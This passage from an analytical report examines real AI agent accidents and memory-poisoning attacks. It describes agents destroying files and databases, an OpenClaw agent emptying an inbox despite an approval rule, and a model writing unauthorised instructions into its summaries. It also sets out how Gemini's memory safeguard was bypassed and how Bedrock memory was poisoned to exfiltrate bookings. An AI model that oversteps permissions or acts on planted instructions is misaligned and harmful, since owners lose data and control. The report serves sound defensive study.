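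The evidence for this accident is thinner. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* cites a Reddit post that has since disappeared. SC Media UK's short summary, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, and InternetUA's fuller account, *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), both draw on TechRadar, so all three articles rely on one developer's account.

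That developer had asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data. The agent was to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. It completed ten of eleven jobs without trouble. The last was to rebuild the test area, which contained 614 Windows "junctions". A junction looks like an ordinary folder but points to another place on the disk, and these pointed to the developer's working files.

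While clearing out the test area, the agent followed the junctions and deleted everything they led to. It removed about 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Roughly 7,300 were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were live. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no copy on another machine, which many commenters on Reddit criticised.

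Human approval might not have prevented this. If the agent had asked for permission to clear the test area, the developer would have had every reason to agree. Read-only access to the originals would have worked better because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the junctions.

Agents have made similar mistakes with home folders, which hold a user's personal files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had deleted files unexpectedly. Most often, the model tried to point the computer's name for the home folder to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. The users had given it full access without a sandbox, which limits what a program can touch. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that Claude mistook a home folder for a temporary backup.

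In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity describes losing an entire database while Gemini 3.1 Pro was trying to fix a login problem.

### OpenClaw: an instruction lost in a summary

In the best-known case of a lost instruction, the OpenClaw agent was working on the inbox of Yue, an executive at Meta. It was supposed to show Yue its plan and get approval before changing anything. Instead it moved hundreds of emails to the bin or the archive. According to *OpenClaw Goes Rogue*, an article on an unofficial website about the agent, Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to shut it down at the computer it was running on.

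The article attributes the deletions to compaction, which reportedly dropped the instruction to wait for approval. That is plausible, but the agent's later account neither confirms it nor rules it out. When asked about the instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It may have lost the instruction and only been agreeing with what Yue had just written, or the instruction may still have been in its context, in which case compaction wasn't the cause. A copy of the agent's context from just before the first deletion would show whether the instruction was still there.

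There is better evidence that long runs weaken the effect of instructions in general. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. This could happen because a summary of the run leaves out the instruction, or because the model gives it less weight among all the other text.

Repeated summaries make the loss more likely. Suppose each compaction has a 95% chance of keeping a particular instruction. The chance that it survives ten compactions is

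0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The 95% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a safety rule shouldn't exist only in the conversation. Software could add the rule again after every compaction. For email, letting the agent label messages but not delete them would be safer still, because no summary can change the agent's permissions.

After the accident, OpenClaw saved the rule about approval to its persistent memory. That could help in later sessions if the software retrieves the note and the model follows it.

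A summary can also carry a false claim forward. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (Vaughan, 2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes how this can happen when a program is interrupted. The agent accurately records what appeared on the screen, but the screen no longer matches what the program did. For example, a booking agent might see a confirmation number just before the connection drops, and its summary would then list the flight as booked even if the airline never saved the booking. The model hasn't hallucinated, because its input supported the claim. But at the next step the agent has only the summary, with no sign that the result needs checking.

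OpenAI has reported that, in rare cases, a model in training wrote unauthorised instructions into its own summaries.

### Separating the causes

| Case | False belief | Excess permission | Instruction | Backup | Same mistake by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The deletion would affect only staging | A token for managing domains could delete live data | Rule against destructive commands, not followed | Off-site copy, recovered later | Probably harmless |
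| July database | The database was disposable, or Prisma wouldn't wipe it | Full access to the live database | None known to be lost | Partial | Harmful if the user ran the command |
| 48,218 files | The junctions were ordinary folders | Could delete the originals | Remembered, but broken by mistake | None on another machine | Harmful if the user ran the command |
| OpenClaw | None established | Could remove email without approval | Lost or disregarded | Bin and archive, probably | Harmless |

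In the three deletions of company or project data, a false belief led the agent to take the harmful action, and excess permissions let it succeed. Narrower permissions would have prevented all three, whatever the agent believed. How much the owner lost depended largely on backups. The OpenClaw case is different because the agent could have understood what it was deleting.

Not all of these accidents required an agent. A chatbot couldn't have searched PocketOS's files for a token or emptied Yue's inbox. But people often paste commands from chatbots without understanding them, and the Prisma command would have wiped the database whoever ran it. The agent made that accident more likely because it ran the command without giving a person the chance to read it and stop.

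The agents could also have avoided these mistakes with the tools they had. The PocketOS agent could have looked up what the volume was for, and Claude Code could have checked whether a folder was a junction before deleting its contents. The agents in Anthropic's sessions also acted without checking first. An agent's ability to check its work reduces errors only if it checks before it acts, and three of these agents investigated or explained themselves only after the data was gone.

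Some of these false beliefs count as hallucinations only in Lin and colleagues' wider sense. For example, Claude Code acted as though the junctions were ordinary folders but may never have stated that they were.

### Why bias rarely appears as an incident

None of these accidents involves bias, although the experiments found biased decisions in many models. One reason is that people notice a missing database within minutes, while a biased decision usually looks like any other. A rejected applicant doesn't know how the agent treated anyone else.

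Even someone with all the records needs a lot of them. Suppose an agent invites 50% of one group to interview and 45% of another, and the two groups are equally qualified. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, an investigator needs about this many applicants from each group:

n = 7.84 × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55] ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The number rises to about 9,800 for a gap of two percentage points, similar to the one Gao and colleagues found in the oldest model they tested. Real applicants also differ in experience and education, which makes them harder to compare. Matched profiles avoid that problem, but an outsider can't easily send thousands of them through a company's private hiring system.

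We can learn little about AI agents from the best-known US lawsuit over automated hiring, although litigation can force a company to disclose its records. In Mobley v. Workday, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs through the system from 2017, so the complaint began with software older than today's language-model agents. In 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was an "agent" of the employers, using the word in its legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf.

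Bias audits are a more promising source of evidence. New York City requires them for some automated hiring tools. The audits compare selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. Such an audit could reveal a disparity in an agent's decisions, but the rates or scores alone wouldn't show whether it came from the model, the agent's memory or the order in which the agent read the applications. An absence of bias incidents is therefore weak evidence that agents treat people fairly.

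### Why the cases don't give a rate

Public cases, like the incident records behind OWASP's 2026 list, leave out tasks that went well, such as when an agent notices a junction and leaves it alone, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. People are also more likely to post about a dramatic loss, especially if the agent gives a quotable apology, than about a wrong figure in a report.

Media coverage can also make a few cases look like many. The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the July accident, including the original Reddit post. Another dates it to early August, although Antipov and Madden had both written about the accident by 30 July. Repetition by other outlets doesn't confirm a story when nobody has examined the agent's log.

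Anthropic's review is better because it has a denominator, so a rate can be calculated. Still, it covers only one company's staff, many of whom know how these models fail and question their answers. Ordinary users might catch fewer mistakes, but they might also give agents easier work.

The cases also can't show that agents fail more often than people. People deleted databases with Prisma before agents did, and Railway's 48-hour delay on its website protects people who click the wrong button. A fair comparison would give people and agents similar tasks and the same permissions, then count the harmful mistakes each made. It would also have to account for the number of tasks, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes per task could still cause more damage if it does far more tasks.

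Railway may now be able to collect some of this evidence. Customers have 48 hours to reverse a deletion sent by software, so the company could measure what share of agents' deletions they undo and what share of people's. It would need a reliable way to tell the two apart, and the tasks would differ.

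## Poisoning found outside the laboratory

The deletions at PocketOS and elsewhere involved no attacker. There are three levels of evidence for deliberate poisoning in real products: a demonstration by researchers, a discovered attempt, and documented harm to a victim. Researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning several times and investigators have found dozens of attempts, but news coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no confirmed case of harm.

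### Demonstrations on Gemini and Amazon Bedrock

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a document to plant false memories in Google's Gemini. Gemini normally avoids using sensitive tools, such as the one that saves memories, while it processes outside text. According to Rehberger's own account, Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, hidden text in the document bypassed this safeguard by delaying the save until the user's next message. The user had to upload the document, ask for a summary and then answer a follow-up question with an ordinary reply such as "yes" or "no". Gemini treated the save as the user's own request and recorded that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

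Gemini displayed a notice when it saved the memories, so an attentive user could have caught the attack. Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact, but did not rule out a fix. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual could still be significant. An attack on Gemini's memory is also the only real incident that OWASP cites for memory poisoning in its agentic list. If OWASP means this attack, the incident was a test that Rehberger, a researcher, ran on his own paid account.

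The second demonstration led to an action as well as a false memory. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on a travel assistant that the team built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for creating agents. The victim had to give the assistant a link to the attacker's page. Hidden text on the page targeted the summary that the software writes at the end of each session, so the assistant's reply to the user looked normal. Bedrock adds those summaries to the assistant's instructions in later sessions. When the victim returned days later to book another trip, the assistant made the booking and silently sent the details to an outside server.

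Unit 42 ran its test without Guardrails, an optional filter in Bedrock. Amazon responded that turning the filter on gives effective protection. The researchers agree that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this attack and that the platform isn't at fault. Their test therefore shows what can happen to a minimally protected assistant, and we don't know how many companies run one that way. Unlike the experiments on poisoned memory, neither demonstration measured how often the attack fails.

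*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, one of them through poisoned memory.

### Companies that plant recommendations

The best evidence of attempted poisoning comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. They found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The links typically sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts added whole passages of marketing copy.

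Every case involved a real business, one of which sold security products. Several of the websites gave health or financial advice. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools, including a free package called CiteMET that supplies the code for such a button. Promoters present these tools as a new form of search-engine optimisation, so a marketing department could install one without thinking of it as an attack.

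These links could bypass some of the defences that researchers have tested. Marking outside text as untrusted works only if the software can identify which text came from outside, but here the planted request arrives as the user's own message. A provenance record would have to show that the message's text came from the link and that the user only clicked it.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure their effect on users. Its report gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many recommendations changed. Microsoft says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The report's main example, of an executive who signs a large contract after a poisoned recommendation, is hypothetical.

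The number of companies is probably too low, because a review of email traffic misses any button whose link nobody emailed. Microsoft also calls the technique widespread without estimating what share of websites use it. It publishes a query that lets some customers identify which of their users clicked such links. Those customers could then check the users' saved memories to calculate a write rate from real use, which nobody seems to have published.

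The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, puts the number of companies too high, at over 50. That is apparently the number of prompts.

### Propaganda that reaches AI systems

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

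A developer might include the network's pages in training data, which would be training-data poisoning and could affect every user of the model. An assistant might also find the pages through a web search. This affects only the answers for which the assistant retrieves them, and a developer can stop it by blocking the site.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the most widely cited test. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The test used 15 claims, according to a longer version in the AI Incident Database. As evidence of intent to influence the models, Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, a propagandist based in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading such narratives could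 "change worldwide AI". His statement supports the claim of intent, but does not show that the attempt has worked.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of prompts, had used obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with those that endorsed it. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

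All 34 answers that cited the network responded to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. These questions made up 10 of the 13 prompts, and about 11% of the answers to them cited the network. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is usually a "data void", a topic on which reliable information is scarce, rather than deliberate grooming.

That is a good reason not to treat the 33% figure as a guide to everyday use, but it doesn't rule out grooming. If a propagandist publishes thousands of stories on obscure subjects, the stories will mostly appear in answers about those subjects, whether or not the sites were built for that purpose. The paper acknowledges that someone can create a data void artificially. Lawfare takes the more plausible view that gaps in coverage and deliberate seeding both play a part.

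### Propaganda in training data

Newer evidence shows that the network's pages are at least available to developers. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The later figure equals about 0.002% of even a single monthly crawl, which contains roughly two billion pages.

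The researchers couldn't test whether a model had learned this material, because the training data for the large open model they used, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before most of the articles existed. When given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT, the model did reproduce most of the article, which the archive had captured at least 17 times. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. A page's presence in the archive therefore doesn't mean that it passes a developer's filters and is memorized by the model.

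DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data "has already been compromised", and cites the finding that 250 documents can poison a model. But in that experiment, nothing in the training text contradicted the planted gibberish. Much ordinary reporting contradicts false claims about Ukraine, so 250 articles may have far less effect on a model's answers about the war. The experiment is a closer match for false claims about subjects that nobody else has written about.

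### Larger tests in 2026

Several groups have since run larger tests, with results that look contradictory until one compares the questions.

| Test | Questions | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 10 chatbots, 15 claims | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Mostly narrow claims from the network | 416 answers | 5% supported the claim |
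| Demos | Claims by a Russian front organisation | 3,000 answers | About 17% supported or amplified the claims |
| GDI | Contested claims with little mainstream coverage | 256 answers | About 70% repeated the claim, often with a caveat |
| Greene and Shapiro | Drawn from propaganda and from ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% agreed with the propaganda |

The Demos figures come from InternetUA's report on the British think tank's study. They also show that 52% of answers directly rebutted the claims, while 31% used them without mentioning their origin.

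The highest rate comes from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by the Global Disinformation Index, which chose topics where it already knew reliable coverage was missing. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of those answers attributed the claim or questioned it. Claude presented it as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers. Across eight attempts at the same question about a Ukrainian village, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence of a Russian takeover to stating it as fact.

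Greene and Shapiro found a lower rate. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), they used software to generate questions from both propaganda and news reports. Their article *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) gives the results for 6,000 questions and five models. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. These results are the best available guide to what a typical user sees, but GDI's result is more relevant to an agent sent to research an obscure subject.

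*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study of Latvia's 2026 election, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of these citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The citations didn't become more common before the election, which suggests that they came from how the assistants normally search rather than from a coordinated campaign. Data voids don't explain them either, because they were most frequent on well-documented topics. The answers were still generally factual.

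Blocking known propaganda sites may help less than expected. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for only one answer, down from 30 of 34. Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other, too small a difference to show any effect. The same claim may have reached Claude through other sites.

Planted stories can change an AI system's answer. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group that posts false stories for AI systems to collect once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This was more than an attempt, because the false claim appeared in a real product, but it isn't documented harm, since most readers could easily check such an absurd claim. The case also doesn't show that anyone poisoned the model's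 training data, because a search summary can pick up a story from a web page without any change to the model.

### Forcepoint's constructed scenario

In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint warned that attackers could use memory poisoning to take control of agents. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan describes a hypothetical travel assistant that reads a page with hidden text, remembers a fake booking service and recommends it a month later when the user's flight is cancelled. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* calls this a threat model, a description of how an attack could work.

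The warning comes with a short program that simulates the attack without using a language model. The program saves text that fits patterns written to match the attacker's page, then retrieves that text when certain travel words appear and prints it as advice. The attack succeeds because the simulated agent has no way to assess whether the text is reliable. Faizan calls it "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario".

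The simulated defence is similarly limited. It adds 25 points to a memory's risk score if the user hasn't confirmed the memory and another 25 if the memory contains a word such as "booking" or "support", then blocks anything that scores 50. It would therefore block a true but unconfirmed note that a hotel's booking desk closes at ten. The scenario is plausible, and experiments with real agents have measured how often each stage succeeds, but Forcepoint's warning adds no evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

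### Why a successful attack might stay hidden

News coverage from October to early December 2026 follows the same pattern. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, starts from Forcepoint's warning and interviews security specialists about what the technique could do. There seems to be no public report from those months of a person or company losing money or data because of a poisoned memory.

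One possible reason is the delay between cause and effect. Someone who clicks a summary button in March and gets a bad recommendation in May has no reason to connect the two. The agent may also finish its task normally, even after installing a malicious package registered under an invented name. Without a provenance record, even an investigator who finds the note may be unable to tell that an attacker planted it. A company that traces the cause may prefer not to publish it, or may report the case as ordinary fraud.

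A biased recommendation is particularly hard to spot because the recommended company exists and may be a good choice. Suppose a planted note raises the chance that an assistant recommends a certain supplier from 20% to 30%. By the same calculation as for biased hiring, an investigator would need about 290 recommendations with the note and 290 without it to detect the change. No single user asks for that many recommendations. The company that runs the assistant could compare recommendations across its customers, if its privacy rules allowed it.

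Successful attacks may also be rare. Criminals have simpler methods that already work, such as phishing, and a poisoned note is little use to a thief unless the agent can also make payments or read private data. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against some harms than others. If victims reported half of all successful attacks, there would be only a 3% chance that five attacks produced no reports. If they reported 1%, there would be a 5% chance that even 300 attacks produced none. Large thefts are probably closer to the first case, so there are unlikely to have been many. Slanted recommendations are closer to the second, and the companies that run assistants could look for them by searching stored memories for the wording that Microsoft found.
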